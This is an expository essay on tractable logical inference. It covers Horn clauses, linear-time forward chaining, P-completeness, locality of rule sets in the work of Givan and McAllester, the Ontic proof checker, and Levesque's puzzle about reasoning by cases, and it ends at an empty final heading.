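| Kind | As a disjunction | In ordinary form | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact | q | q | There is a hen in the yard. |
| Rule | not p1, or ..., or not pn, or q | if p1 and ... and pn, then q | If there is a dog in the yard, the gate is open. |
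| Prohibition | not p1, or ..., or not pn | p1 to pn are not all true | The gate is not both open and shut. |

Zoe had two clauses outside the hen yard. The clause "not d, or g" is a rule, but "h or d" is not a Horn clause because it has two unnegated atoms.

### Deduction rules as Horn clauses

Suppose that every premise and conclusion in an agent's deduction rules is an atom without variables. Each rule p1, ..., pn ▷ q then corresponds to the Horn rule "if p1 and ... and pn, then q". Each observation and each rule without premises corresponds to a fact. These rules and facts form a Horn theory without prohibitions, which entails exactly the atoms the agent can derive.

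Every line of a derivation is true in any model of the theory, because the facts and rules are true there, so the theory entails every atom the agent can derive. The proof that it entails no other atoms uses the assignment that makes the derivable atoms true and all others false. This assignment makes every fact true, and it makes every rule true because if all of a rule's premises are derivable, one can join their derivations and add the conclusion at the end. The assignment is therefore a model of the theory. Any atom the agent cannot derive is false in this model, so the theory does not entail it.

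The agent thus derives every atomic consequence of its rules and observations. If the situations it cannot rule out are exactly the models of this theory, it explicitly knows every atom that it implicitly knows. The eavesdropper knew has(m) only implicitly because her rules did not include a law that held in every situation: whoever has an encrypted message also has its contents.

The result covers only atoms. Suppose that a dog in the yard (d) means that the gate is open (g). If the gate is not open, then there is no dog in the yard. But an agent that only applies its rules never concludes "not d", because the rule d ▷ g only produces g from d.

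### One model in place of many

The intersection of two assignments makes true exactly the atoms that both make true. If both assignments are models of a Horn theory, so is their intersection. Each fact in the theory is true in both models, so it is true in the intersection. If all the premises of a rule are true in the intersection, they are true in both models. The conclusion is then true in both models, and so in the intersection. A prohibition holds in a model because at least one of its atoms is false there, and that atom is also false in the intersection.

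A theory is consistent if it has at least one model. If a Horn theory with finitely many atoms is consistent, the intersection of all its models is its least model. The atoms true in the least model are true in every model, so they are exactly the atoms the theory entails. For a theory of facts and rules, this is the model constructed above, in which the derivable atoms are true. Adding prohibitions either leaves the least model unchanged or makes the theory inconsistent. A reasoner that can find the least model's row in the truth table therefore needs only that row to answer questions about atoms.

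The models of a Horn theory are closed under intersection, which limits what Horn theories can express. The statement "p or q" has one model in which only p is true and another in which only q is true. Both atoms are false in the intersection of these two models, so "p or q" is false there, and no Horn theory is equivalent to it.

Adding atoms does not help. If a larger Horn theory had one model with p but not q and another with q but not p, their intersection would be a model with neither.

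The converse also holds, so any theory whose models are closed under intersection is equivalent to a Horn theory. In *Horn Approximations of Empirical Data*, Kautz, Kearns and Selman (1994) credit this theorem to McKinsey, who proved a version for equations in 1943, and to Dechter and Pearl, who gave a direct proof for propositional logic in 1992. A theory can therefore be equivalent to a Horn theory even if some of its clauses are not Horn. For example, "p or q" together with "if p then q" has two models, one with only q true and one with both atoms true. Their intersection is the first model, and the two clauses are equivalent to the single fact q.

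If a consistent Horn theory entails "p or q", where p and q are atoms, it must entail p or entail q, since otherwise both would be false in its least model. Someone whose information forms such a theory can therefore know that there is a hen or a dog only if they know that there is a hen or know that there is a dog. No such theory can describe what Zoe knew when she heard rustling, because she knew that there was a hen or a dog but not which.

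### Counting unmet conditions

Forward chaining finds the least model by applying rules to known facts, adding the conclusions, and repeating until nothing new appears. The simplest program searches the theory for a rule it can apply, applies it and starts again. *Horn Formulas*, lecture slides from the Technical University of Munich, proves this method correct and shows that its running time grows at most quadratically with the theory's length. A chain of 1,000 rules comes close to that bound if the program meets them in reverse order, because it then searches the list 1,000 times and gains one atom each time.

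In 1984 William Dowling and Jean Gallier published an algorithm whose running time is proportional to the length of the theory. For each rule, the program keeps a counter of the premises it has not yet established. For each atom, it keeps a list of the rules that have the atom as a premise. It then proceeds as follows:

1. Set each rule's counter to its number of premises, and put the facts in a queue.
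2. Take an atom from the queue, and subtract one from the counter of every rule on the atom's list.
3. Whenever a counter reaches zero, put the rule's conclusion in the queue, unless it has been there before.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the queue is empty.

A prohibition has a counter too. If it reaches zero, the theory has no model.

Suppose that Zoe hears clucking (c), sees that the gate is open (g) and learns that the neighbour's dog is loose (l). She has six rules:

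| Rule | Premises and conclusion | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | c ▷ h | If something is clucking, there is a hen in the yard. |
| 2 | g, l ▷ d | If the gate is open and the neighbour's dog is loose, there is a dog in the yard. |
| 3 | h, d ▷ r | If there is a hen and a dog, the hen is at risk. |
| 4 | r ▷ w | If the hen is at risk, feeding has to wait. |
| 5 | h, s ▷ f | If there is a hen and the gate is shut, Zoe can feed it. |
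| 6 | w, g ▷ t | If feeding has to wait and the gate is open, Zoe must tell the neighbour. |

Each row of the next table gives the six counters after the program has dealt with one atom from the queue.

| Atom | Rule 1 | Rule 2 | Rule 3 | Rule 4 | Rule 5 | Rule 6 | Added to the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (start) | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | c, g, l |
| c | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | h |
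| g | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | |
| l | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | d |
| h | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| d | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | r |
| r | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | w |
| w | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | t |
| t | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | |

The least model makes c, g, l, h, d, r, w and t true. It makes s and f false, because nothing established that the gate is shut, so the counter of rule 5 never reached zero. Zoe concludes that she must tell the neighbour, but she has no grounds to conclude that she can feed the hen.

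No atom enters the queue twice, so the program subtracts at most once for each premise of each rule. Zoe's rules have ten premises in total, and the program made nine subtractions. A truth table for the ten atoms would have 1,024 rows.

The idea is older than the 1984 paper. According to Van Gelder's *Linear Time Unit Resolution for Propositional Formulas* (1995), computer scientists had linear-time algorithms for equivalent problems about formal grammars and databases in the 1970s. Dowling and Gallier recognised the connection and adapted one of these algorithms.

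Van Gelder also found that a direct translation of the counter method into Prolog takes quadratic time, because Prolog copies an atom's entire list whenever the program adds a rule to it. Storing each entry separately restores linear time. On a formula of 3,296 clauses from a real application, the corrected program was about 14% faster, and the gain would be larger if each atom occurred in more clauses.

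Reasoning backwards can be far slower than forward chaining on the same rules. Prolog normally starts from the goal, looks for a rule that would yield it, and then tries to establish that rule's premises. Brachman and Levesque (2005), in *Reasoning with Horn Clauses*, give an example with two series of atoms, p0, p1, p2, ... and q0, q1, q2, .... If either atom at one level is true, both atoms at the next level are true. To establish p50, the backward method tries p49 and then q49. For each of these it tries p48 and q48, and so on. If there are no facts, it fails only after about 2⁵⁰ steps, which would take 13 days at a billion steps per second. The theory has only 200 rules, and forward chaining stops at once because it has no facts to start from.

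An agent that has these rules but can only reason backward therefore lacks the fast procedure that feasible knowledge requires. Backward reasoning has the advantage of using only rules relevant to the question, whereas forward chaining derives every conclusion it can, relevant or not.

### Answering a query by adding its negation

Now suppose Zoe has heard the clucking and knows the dog is loose, but cannot see the gate. She wants to know whether an open gate would mean that she must tell the neighbour. As a clause, the query is "not g, or t", which is false only if g is true and t is false. So she adds g to her theory as a fact and "not t" as a prohibition, and runs the algorithm. It derives t, as in the table, and this violates the prohibition. So no model of her original theory makes the query false, which means that the theory entails it.

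If she asks instead whether, if the gate is shut, she must tell the neighbour, she adds s and "not t". The program derives only h and f before it stops, without reaching a contradiction, so the answer is no. The assignment it has built, with c, l, s, h and f true and the other atoms false, is a counterexample.

The method works for any clause. Each negated atom in the query becomes a new fact and each unnegated atom becomes a prohibition, so the enlarged theory is always Horn. The method also allows the backward inference that the rules alone could not make. To test whether there is no dog when the gate is not open, Zoe adds d as a fact and prohibits g, then derives g, which is a contradiction. She can also test whether her theory entails "h or d", although a Horn theory could not contain this clause.

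A query of several clauses joined by "and" takes one run per clause. The method fails for queries of arbitrary form, because the negation of such a query need not be a set of Horn clauses. No other polynomial-time method works for them unless P equals NP, since it would have to recognise every tautology.

### Every polynomial-time problem as Horn inference

Deciding whether a Horn theory entails an atom is P-complete. This means that the problem is in P and that every other problem in P can be translated into it by a simple procedure. A procedure allowed polynomial time could solve the original problem itself and pass on only the answer, so theorists usually limit the procedure to an amount of memory proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

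One proof, which Greenlaw, Hoover and Ruzzo (1995), in *Limits to Parallel Computation*, outline, turns the run of a computer into a Horn theory. The computer is a Turing machine, which reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. What a cell will contain after the next step depends only on what it and its two neighbours contain now, if the contents include a mark for the machine's position and internal state. For each cell i, time t and possible contents a, b and c, there is a rule:

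if cells i − 1, i and i + 1 contain a, b and c at time t, then cell i contains f(a, b, c) at time t + 1

The machine's program determines the function f, and the input on the tape supplies the facts. Forward chaining reproduces the run step by step and derives an atom for acceptance if and only if the machine accepts. Ten million rules are enough for 100 steps on 100 cells with ten possible contents each. If the machine's running time is polynomial, so is the number of rules.

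Horn theories are thus as powerful as polynomial-time rules can be. If a program can decide in polynomial time what an agent explicitly knows, the agent can also be described as reasoning from Horn rules. But the atoms in that description are about tape cells, not hens or messages, so an analyst would learn no more from it than from the program.

The linear-time algorithm does not imply that every problem in P can be solved in linear time, as Krötzsch (2016) cautions in *Expressive Power and Complexity of Datalog*. Translating a problem into rules makes the input longer. A machine that takes n³ steps may use about n³ cells, so recording each cell at each step can take about n⁶ rules.

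Horn theories cannot express "p or q", even though Horn inference is P-complete. Garg's *A Systematic Approach to Algorithms* describes a linear-time test for whether a theory has a model when every clause has exactly two parts, each an atom or a negated atom. "p or q" is such a clause. Because the test takes polynomial time, one can translate the question of whether such a theory has a model into Horn inference. The resulting Horn theory gives the right answer, but it does not have the same models as the original.

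### What more processors can and cannot do

A problem is in the class NC if a polynomial number of processors working in parallel can solve it in time bounded by a fixed power of log n, where n is the size of the input. When n is one million, (log n)² is about 400, so parallel processing can be much faster than using a single processor. If Horn inference were in NC, every problem in P would be too, because the translations from those problems into Horn inference are easy to carry out in parallel. Nobody has proved that P and NC differ, but Greenlaw and colleagues note that algorithm designers have failed to find an NC algorithm for any P-complete problem.

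The obstacle is that a rule cannot fire until all its premises are known. In Zoe's example, two processors could apply rules 1 and 2 at the same time, but rules 3, 4 and 6 have to follow one after another. For theories with at most three atoms per clause, Vishkin, in *Parallel unit propagation*, gives an algorithm that takes time proportional to

N/p + h log N

where N is the total length of the clauses, p is the number of processors and h is the length of the longest chain of dependencies. Adding processors reduces only the first term. A theory with a million rules and short chains benefits greatly, while one whose million rules form a single chain hardly benefits at all.

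General Horn inference is hard to divide among processors because a rule can join several premises with "and". Krötzsch notes that inference remains P-complete even if every rule has exactly two premises. With one premise per rule, however, inference only requires following arrows from one atom to another, a problem in NC.

Past failure to find a parallel method is not conclusive evidence that none exists. *Bipartite Matching is in NC* (Chatterjee, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) settled whether bipartite matching, the task of pairing members of two groups when only some pairs are acceptable, is in NC. That question had been open since the 1980s, according to Aaronson in *Bipartite matching is in NC!*. But nobody has shown that bipartite matching is P-complete, so the result does not bring the rest of P into NC.

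### Horn inference in large systems

SAT solvers use unit resolution, a form of forward chaining that works on any clause. If all but one of a clause's parts are known to be false, the remaining part must be true. This always determines whether a Horn theory has a model, but it may stop without an answer on other theories. Van Gelder explains that a solver runs unit resolution between guesses to draw quick conclusions and avoid unnecessary search. The solver runs it so often that anything slower than linear time is rarely practical.

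Other systems, such as SNOMED CT, rely on Horn-like rules for all their inferences. SNOMED CT is a terminology for medical records, with more than 350,000 concepts, including diseases, procedures and body parts. Its editors write definitions in a restricted language based on the description logic EL. A program then classifies the terminology by working out which concepts are special cases of others.

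Consider a simplified set of definitions. Influenzal pneumonia is a pneumonia that an influenza virus causes, and every influenza virus is a virus. Anything that a virus causes is a viral disorder. Anything that is both a pneumonia and a viral disorder is a viral pneumonia. The program uses general rules such as these:

- If every A is a B, and every B is a C, then every A is a C.
- If every A is a B and a C, and everything that is both a B and a C is a D, then every A is a D.
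- If some B causes every A, every B is a C, and everything that some C causes is a D, then every A is a D.

It infers from the third rule that every influenzal pneumonia is a viral disorder, and from the second that it is a viral pneumonia, so no editor has to enter either fact.

The letters in these rules are variables that stand only for concepts already in the terminology. One can therefore replace each rule with its finitely many instances, which are Horn rules over atoms such as "every influenza virus is a virus". This would not be possible for rules that keep constructing new terms, like those the eavesdropper uses to compose messages.

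The number of possible conclusions grows with the square of the number of concepts, so classification takes polynomial time. But 350,000 concepts make more than 120 billion pairs, so checking every pair would be slow. Efficient classifiers generate only the conclusions that follow. One such classifier is ELK, whose developers reported in 2011 that it could classify SNOMED CT in as little as five seconds.

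EL is this fast because it leaves out "not" and "or". Its users can state that every viral infection is an infection, but not that every infection is viral, bacterial, fungal or parasitic, because that would require a rule with a disjunction as its conclusion.

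## Rules about structured objects and the condition of locality

Some rules keep building new terms, as the eavesdropper's rules for composing messages do. Another example is this rule about counting:

number(x) ▷ number(s(x))

Here s(x) is the successor of x, the number after it. From number(0), forward chaining derives number(s(0)), then number(s(s(0))), and so on without end. A program that must finish this derivation before answering "no" will never answer "no". For some rule sets, no procedure can answer every query correctly, because rules that build new terms can simulate any computer program, and no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

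Many other rule sets that build terms are easy to reason with. Givan and McAllester, in *Polynomial-time Computation via Local Inference Relations*, study a condition called locality that explains why.

### Datalog, superficial and local rules

In this setting a fact consists of a predicate, such as "has" or "number", applied to terms that stand for objects. A fact mentions those terms and all their parts. For example, has(encr(m, k1)) mentions encr(m, k1), m and k1.

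The simplest rule sets are datalog programs, which database designers use to answer queries. They have variables and constants but no other operation symbols, so they cannot build anything. This program finds routes between towns:

- road(x, y) ▷ route(x, y)
- route(x, y), road(y, z) ▷ route(x, z)

With 100 towns, there are at most 10,000 routes to derive, and the second rule has a million instances.

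A rule set is superficial if every term in a rule's conclusion also occurs in one of its premises. Such rules may contain operation symbols, but they can only take terms apart or rearrange them. The eavesdropper's four reading rules and ordinary datalog rules are superficial. Forward chaining with superficial rules always stops, since it never introduces a new term.

A rule set is local if every derivable fact has a derivation that mentions only terms occurring in the premises or in the fact itself. Other derivations of the same fact may mention other terms. Superficial rule sets are local because all their derivations mention only terms in the premises.

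The eavesdropper's composing rules are not superficial, because the conclusion constr(encr(m, k)) contains the term encr(m, k), which does not appear in the premises constr(m) and constr(k). But Pucella points out that the eavesdropper's system is local. To construct a message t, she must either already have it or build it from its parts, and the same is true of each part. She has only the messages she has received and what she can get by taking them apart. She therefore never needs to consider a term that occurs in neither t nor those messages. For example, to find out whether she can construct encr(m, k2), she can ignore m followed by m and all the longer messages she could make from it.

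The following two rules are not local:

- P(x) ▷ P(f(x))
- P(f(f(x))) ▷ Q(x)

From P(a), an agent can derive P(f(a)), then P(f(f(a))), and then Q(a). But P(a) and Q(a) mention only a, and neither rule is useful with a alone. An agent that considered only the terms in its evidence and the question would wrongly conclude that Q(a) does not follow.

### The tractability lemma

In 1993 McAllester published a proof that, for any finite rule set, a program can decide in polynomial time whether a fact can be derived from a set of premises using only terms that appear in the premises or the fact itself. He proved this by counting what such a derivation could contain.

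1. Let n be the number of different terms that the premises and the fact mention. If no predicate has more than k places, each predicate yields at most nᵏ facts about these terms.
2. If no rule has more than v variables, each rule has at most nᵛ instances that mention only these terms.
3. The program works in rounds. In each round it checks every instance to see whether all its premises are known and its conclusion is new.
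4. Every round except the last adds at least one fact, so the number of rounds is at most one more than the number of possible facts.

The number of checks is therefore at most a constant times nᵏ⁺ᵛ, and each check takes polynomial time. Since k and v depend only on the rules, they do not grow with the question. If the rule set is local, every derivable fact has a derivation of this restricted kind, so the program decides derivability in general.

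A tighter bound is possible. The instances the program lists are Horn rules without variables, so the method of counting unmet premises processes each one only once. For a two-place predicate and rules with three variables, this reduces n⁵ checks to about n³ steps. With 100 terms, that is about a million steps instead of ten billion checks.

In the lemma, the size of a question is the number of different terms in it, which can be far smaller than the number of symbols needed to write it. For example, if we join m to itself, then join the result to itself, and so on for 30 joins in total, the final message contains m more than a billion times but has only 31 different terms.

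### Monotone operators

Givan and McAllester illustrate locality with an operator f that turns sets into sets. For example, f(x) could be the set of people who have a friend in x. Write x ≤ y if every member of x is also in y. If x ≤ y, then anyone with a friend in x has a friend in y, so f(x) ≤ f(y). An operator with this property is called monotone. Three rules describe it:

- ▷ x ≤ x
- x ≤ y, y ≤ z ▷ x ≤ z
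- x ≤ y ▷ f(x) ≤ f(y)

Forward chaining with these rules never stops. From a ≤ b, it derives f(a) ≤ f(b), then f(f(a)) ≤ f(f(b)), and so on.

The rules are local because an agent can always remove intermediate terms that occur in neither the premises nor the question. Suppose a derivation combines f(u) ≤ f(v) and f(v) ≤ f(w) to get f(u) ≤ f(w), where f(v) is such a term. Since no premise mentions f(v), both inequalities must ultimately come from the third rule, applied to u ≤ v and v ≤ w. The agent can instead combine u ≤ v and v ≤ w to get u ≤ w, then apply the third rule once. If v is also unmentioned, the agent can remove it in the same way.

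To make forward chaining stop, Givan and McAllester add a predicate M, for "mentioned", and rewrite the rules:

- M(f(x)) ▷ M(x)
- x ≤ y ▷ M(x)
- x ≤ y ▷ M(y)
- M(x) ▷ x ≤ x
- M(x), M(y), M(z), x ≤ y, y ≤ z ▷ x ≤ z
- M(f(x)), M(f(y)), x ≤ y ▷ f(x) ≤ f(y)

These rules are superficial. Suppose the premises are a ≤ b and f(b) ≤ c, and the question is whether f(a) ≤ c. The program starts by recording that f(a) and c appear in the question.

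| Step | Fact | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a ≤ b | premise |
| 2 | f(b) ≤ c | premise |
| 3 | M(f(a)) | in the question |
| 4 | M(c) | in the question |
| 5 | M(f(b)) | from step 2 |
| 6 | f(a) ≤ f(b) | monotonicity, from steps 1, 3 and 5 |
| 7 | f(a) ≤ c | transitivity, from steps 2 to 6 |

If the program runs until it can derive nothing more, it ends with nine facts of the form x ≤ y about the five mentioned terms. It derives none about f(f(a)), because nothing makes M(f(f(a))) true. The same conversion turns any local rule set into a superficial one that gives the same answers.

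### Every polynomial-time predicate has local rules

In the previous section, the Horn theory that encoded a computer's run grew with the input. A fixed set of rules with variables can instead handle inputs of every size. Moshe Vardi and Neil Immerman independently showed in the 1980s that datalog can express every polynomial-time property of finite databases, provided each database lists its entries in some order.

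Givan and McAllester prove a similar result for predicates on terms, without assuming an order. For any such predicate computable in polynomial time, there is a superficial rule set that derives "accept" from input(t) exactly when the predicate is true of t. The rules treat the parts of t as database entries, put them in order, and run a datalog program on the result.

Ordering the parts requires rules that establish when two of them are different, even though the rules don't use negation. Two terms are different if their outermost symbols differ, or if they have the same outermost symbol but different terms in some position. Both conditions are positive facts, so rules can derive them.

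With local rules, the agent can derive Q(t) itself from no premises. Superficial rules can't do this because they have no term to start from. The proof adds the input t to every fact as an extra argument, so everything in the derivation is about t or its parts, all of which appear in the question.

A parser is a more natural example. Suppose a grammar says that a sentence is a noun phrase followed by a verb, and that a noun phrase is an article followed by a noun. Let A(x, y) mean that removing a phrase of type A from the start of x leaves y. Each line of the grammar becomes a rule such as

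article(x, y), noun(y, z) ▷ noun-phrase(x, z)

In "the hen clucks", "the" is an article whose removal leaves "hen clucks", and "hen" is a noun whose removal leaves "clucks". So "the hen" is a noun phrase whose removal leaves "clucks", which is a verb. The rules also apply to infinitely many other sentences, but because they are local, the parser need only consider the endings of the sentence being parsed. A sentence of n words has n + 1 endings, counting the empty one, and the rule has three variables, so parsing takes time proportional to n³.

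Local rules capture all of polynomial time, including computations that are too slow to be practical. The rule with 300 variables that finds 300 mutual friends is a datalog rule, and therefore local. Locality makes the running time easier to see, because the number of variables in the rules limits its exponent. *Course Notes on Inference Rules* (McAllester, 1995) gives a theorem for working out how a rule set's running time grows. The theorem is useful to programmers, who have written programs as forward-chaining rules since the 1970s.

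### Recognising and repairing rule sets

Some important rule sets are local even though this is hard to see, such as the four rules for equality: everything equals itself, equality works in both directions, things equal to the same thing equal each other, and one may substitute equals for equals. Dexter Kozen and Robert Shostak had independently shown that a program can use congruence closure to decide in polynomial time what follows from these rules. *Automatic Recognition of Tractability in Inference Relations* (McAllester, 1990) describes a procedure that establishes this from the rules alone.

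*Congruence closure with ACI function symbols* adds operations such as set union, where order and grouping don't matter and combining a thing with itself leaves it unchanged. With a local rule set, deciding equality with these operations takes cubic time. Dropping just the last condition, which addition doesn't satisfy, makes the problem require exponential space.

No procedure recognises every local rule set, as Givan and McAllester (1991), in *Tractable Inference Relations*, showed. For any computer program, one can write local rules that derive H(t) exactly when t is a complete record of a run in which the program halts. Now add the rule

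H(x) ▷ halts

The fact "halts" contains no terms. If the program halts, "halts" can be derived without any premises, but only through the record t, which does not appear in the question, so the enlarged set is not local. If the program never halts, the enlarged set is local. A general test for locality would therefore determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

Givan and McAllester give a partial test for locality that is still useful. They imagine permitting an agent to use more terms, one at a time. A rule set fails to be local exactly when permitting one more term at some point lets the agent derive a new fact about the terms it already had. The test works backwards from the rules in search of such a case, and a case it finds often suggests how to repair the rules.

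The two rules about P and Q are not local, because P(f(a)) yields Q(a) only if f(f(a)) is permitted as well as a and f(a). Adding the rule P(f(x)) ▷ Q(x) fixes this, but P(a) still yields Q(a) only if f(a) is permitted. Adding P(x) ▷ Q(x) fixes that case too. The resulting four rules are local and derive the same facts as the original two.

Givan and McAllester compare three classes of local rule sets that a program can recognise:

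| Class | Condition | What the test does |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded-local | A fixed number of steps is always enough to find what one more permitted term contributes. | It confirms every member but may run forever on other sets. |
| Inductively-local | The cases found by working backwards can serve as the hypotheses of a proof by induction that no failure exists. | It confirms every member and finds a failure in every non-local set. It runs forever on local sets outside the class. |
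| Saturated | Roughly, the set already contains the rules one would get by combining its members through larger terms. | It always gives an answer. |

David Basin and Harald Ganzinger introduced the class of saturated rule sets. The test for membership in it is the most dependable, but most natural local rule sets need extra rules to become saturated. For a monotone operator f, one such rule is "x ≤ z, y ≤ f(x) ▷ y ≤ f(z)". The extra rules make each run slower, but the running time remains cubic.

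The inductive test confirmed that a set of eight rules for lattices is local. Lattices are orderings in which any two things have a least upper bound and a greatest lower bound, as any two sets have a union and an intersection. The rule set is not bounded-local. The rules are complete for deciding whether one inequality between lattice expressions follows from others, so the test in effect proved that a program can do this in cubic time. Givan and McAllester know of no natural local rule set that the inductive test fails to confirm. They conjecture that any polynomial-time rule set can be made local by adding rules that do not change its original consequences.

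### Propositional rules that run in linear time

Pucella uses another of McAllester's results to give an agent some propositional logic. Eleven rules let the agent add or remove double negations, join statements with "and" or separate them, and infer "p or q" from either part. Given "if p then q", the agent can infer q from p, and "not p" from "not q". From a contradiction it can infer anything. Adding these rules to a local system leaves it local, and inference with the eleven rules alone takes linear time.

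The speed is possible because the agent only needs to consider statements that occur in its evidence or the question, along with their parts. To apply the rule "p, q ▷ p and q", for example, a program only has to look at the compound statements among these, each of which determines its own two parts. The number of instances it tries therefore grows in proportion to the number of statements, rather than to the square of that number, as it would if the program tried every pair.

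The rules cannot be complete unless P equals NP, and some of the inferences they miss are simple. Suppose Zoe knows that the gate is open. If she also has "if the gate is open, then it is not shut", she can infer that it is not shut. If she instead has the equivalent statement "it is not the case that the gate is open and the gate is shut", she cannot, because her rules for conditionals apply only if the second part of the "and" is negated. A modeller could add a rule for this case.

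### Considering only what is mentioned

Locality can be read as the claim that knowers lose nothing by considering only the things mentioned in their evidence or the question. One might therefore define explicit knowledge by restricted derivations even if the rules are not local. The tractability lemma covers every finite rule set, so knowledge defined this way is decidable in polynomial time.

The set of sentences an agent accepts when asked need not be closed under the agent's own rules. Suppose an agent has P(a) and the two original rules about P and Q. Asked about P(f(f(a))), it says yes, because the question brings f(a) and f(f(a)) to its attention. Asked about Q(a), it says no, even though one of its rules leads from P(f(f(a))) to Q(a) in a single step. Konolige assumed closure to avoid such cases. They never occur when the rules are local, but any set of rules that is not local produces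 them for some premises.

Human proofs often depend on objects that the theorem does not mention. To prove that the angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees, we draw a line through one corner parallel to the opposite side. *ONTIC* (McAllester 1987) discusses a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational. If it were a fraction p/q, then p²/q² would equal 2. But p² and q² each have an even number of prime factors, so their quotient, if it is a whole number, does too, whereas 2 has only one. Someone who considered only what the theorem mentions would not find this proof, because it depends on prime factors.

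One reply is that locality separates obvious inference from discovery. Finding the parallel line is a discovery, but once someone has drawn it, the rest is easy to follow. Ontic, the proof-checking program that McAllester's thesis describes, divides the work this way. The user names a few objects to focus on, such as a lattice and an arbitrary member of it. The program then draws on a library of hundreds of facts but derives only statements about those objects. Without this restriction, forward chaining from the library would produce an unmanageable number of conclusions. Ontic used this method to check a proof of the Stone representation theorem, a substantial result about lattices, starting from the axioms of set theory.

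Questions can also supply the missing objects. If the agent with P(a) is first asked about P(f(f(a))) and remembers its answer, it can then answer the question about Q(a). Similarly, in Plato's *Meno*, Socrates draws the diagonal of a square and leads a slave by questions to see how to double the square's area. Crawford and Kuipers (1991) describe a system that retrieves only facts it can reach along available paths. They call a related property of this system Socratic completeness, meaning that for anything that follows from what the system knows, some series of earlier questions enables it to answer.

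This reply works well as a way to divide work between a person and a proof checker. It also has a computational advantage over the definition of obviousness that Martin Davis proposed in 1981, which another proof checker, Mizar, adopted. Davis's definition requires a program to decide whether sets of clauses are satisfiable, which is an NP-complete problem. However, the reply only approximates what people find obvious, as McAllester found when he compared Ontic with human readers.

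Ontic can sometimes prove in one step a statement that takes people several. In a lattice with a least and a greatest member, two members are complements if their greatest lower bound is the least member and their least upper bound is the greatest. If the lattice also obeys the distributive law, no member has more than one complement. Ontic proves this in one step, but people need a chain of about seven equations. McAllester attributes the difference to congruence closure, which substitutes equals for equals in expressions that nobody is focusing on. A weaker method that substitutes only for the objects in focus would find the proof in one step only if the user named seven objects at once, which is probably more than people can attend to.

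Time is another limit. People recognise an obvious statement in about a second. McAllester estimates that a neuron takes one to ten milliseconds to perform a simple logical operation, so only 100 to 1,000 operations can happen in sequence in that time. A long chain of inferences would therefore take too long even if it mentioned very few objects.

Ontic also fails to make some inferences that are obvious to people. For example, anyone who knows the rules of chess accepts that a white pawn never reaches the first rank, because it starts on the second and never moves backwards. Ontic's user has to state an induction on the number of moves and guide the program through each part of the proof.

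McAllester, in *Observations on Cognitive Judgments*, gives a pair of examples that is harder to explain. It is obvious that a king can reach every square of an empty chessboard, and true but not obvious that a knight can. The same datalog rule settles both questions:

reached(x), move(x, y) ▷ reached(y)

Both questions involve 64 squares. The king has 420 possible moves and the knight 336, and the king can reach any square from any other in at most seven moves, the knight in at most six. By all these measures the knight's question is at least as easy. Perhaps the difference is that a king can step directly onto a neighbouring square, whereas someone thinking about the knight first has to discover that it can get there in three moves.

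## Reasoning by cases: what rule-following leaves out

Hector Levesque, who proposed the logic of implicit and explicit belief, also devised a puzzle that most people get wrong. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married, and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried person? The possible answers are "yes", "no" and "cannot be determined".

The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is married, she is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she is unmarried, Jack, who is married, is looking at her.

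Let a be "Anne is married", b "Anne is unmarried" and c "a married person is looking at an unmarried person". The puzzle then comes down to three clauses:

- if a then c
- if b then c
- a or b

Forward chaining on the two rules derives nothing, because neither a nor b is a known fact. The third clause is not Horn, and no Horn theory can express it. But a reasoner can use it by splitting the problem into cases. She supposes a and derives c, then drops a, supposes b and derives c again. One of the two suppositions must be true, so c is true.

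She could also suppose that the answer is no. Anne then cannot be married, since she is looking at George, and she cannot be unmarried, since Jack is looking at her. That contradicts "a or b". This splits on c instead of a, and the case in which c is true needs no work. Either way, she has to suppose something she does not know.

### What cases cost

With k independent two-way disjunctions there can be 2ᵏ combinations of cases, or more than a billion for thirty disjunctions.

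A reasoner can sometimes avoid most of this work. Suppose thirty people of unknown marital status stand in a line between Jack and George, each looking at the next. The reasoner can assume that no married person is looking at an unmarried one, instead of checking a billion combinations. Jack is married, so the first person in the line must be married, then the second, and so on. After 31 steps, the reasoner concludes that George is married, which is false.

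No polynomial-time method can find a shortcut through the cases for every theory unless P equals NP, because entailment is coNP-complete. A designer who wants an agent to reason by cases in feasible time therefore has to limit the cases it considers.

### How people answer the puzzle

In Scientific American's *Rational and Irrational Thought*, the psychologist Keith Stanovich reports that more than 80% of people choose "cannot be determined". For *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, Cresswell and Speelman (2020) gave the puzzle to 197 volunteers at an Australian university as the last of ten problems on an untimed questionnaire.

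| Group | People | Correct | "Cannot be determined" |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year students with weak school mathematics | 62 | 19% | 71% |
| First-year students with fair to good school mathematics | 27 | 19% | 81% |
| First-year students of advanced mathematics | 34 | 29% | 68% |
| Second-year students of advanced mathematics | 44 | 48% | 52% |
| Academics in the mathematical sciences | 30 | 53% | 47% |

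The first two groups' error rates were close to Stanovich's figure, and nearly half of the academics were wrong too. The differences between the groups don't show that studying mathematics helps, since people who are good at such puzzles may be more likely to study it. Cresswell and Speelman also could not establish who had seen the problems before.

People rarely fail to apply a rule forwards. *Advanced Mathematical Study and the Development of Conditional Reasoning Skills* cites earlier research on what people infer from "if p then q" and one further premise:

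| Further premise | Conclusion | People who draw it | Valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | q | around 100% | yes |
| not q | not p | 60% | yes |
| q | p | 75% | no |
| not p | not q | 55% | no |

Ragni, Dames and Johnson-Laird (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Conditional Reasoning*, combined 39 experiments with 2,378 participants. They excluded anyone who did not infer q from p, which they consider so basic that not doing it is a failure to reason. Only 18% of the remaining participants drew both valid conclusions and neither invalid one. The largest group, 42%, drew all four, as if "if" meant "if and only if".

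So nearly everyone can take the step from a to c, or from b to c, but most people do not solve a puzzle that requires taking both. The comparison is rough because the people and the tasks were different. The puzzle also leaves "a or b" unstated, so the reader has to think of it.

### Unable or not trying

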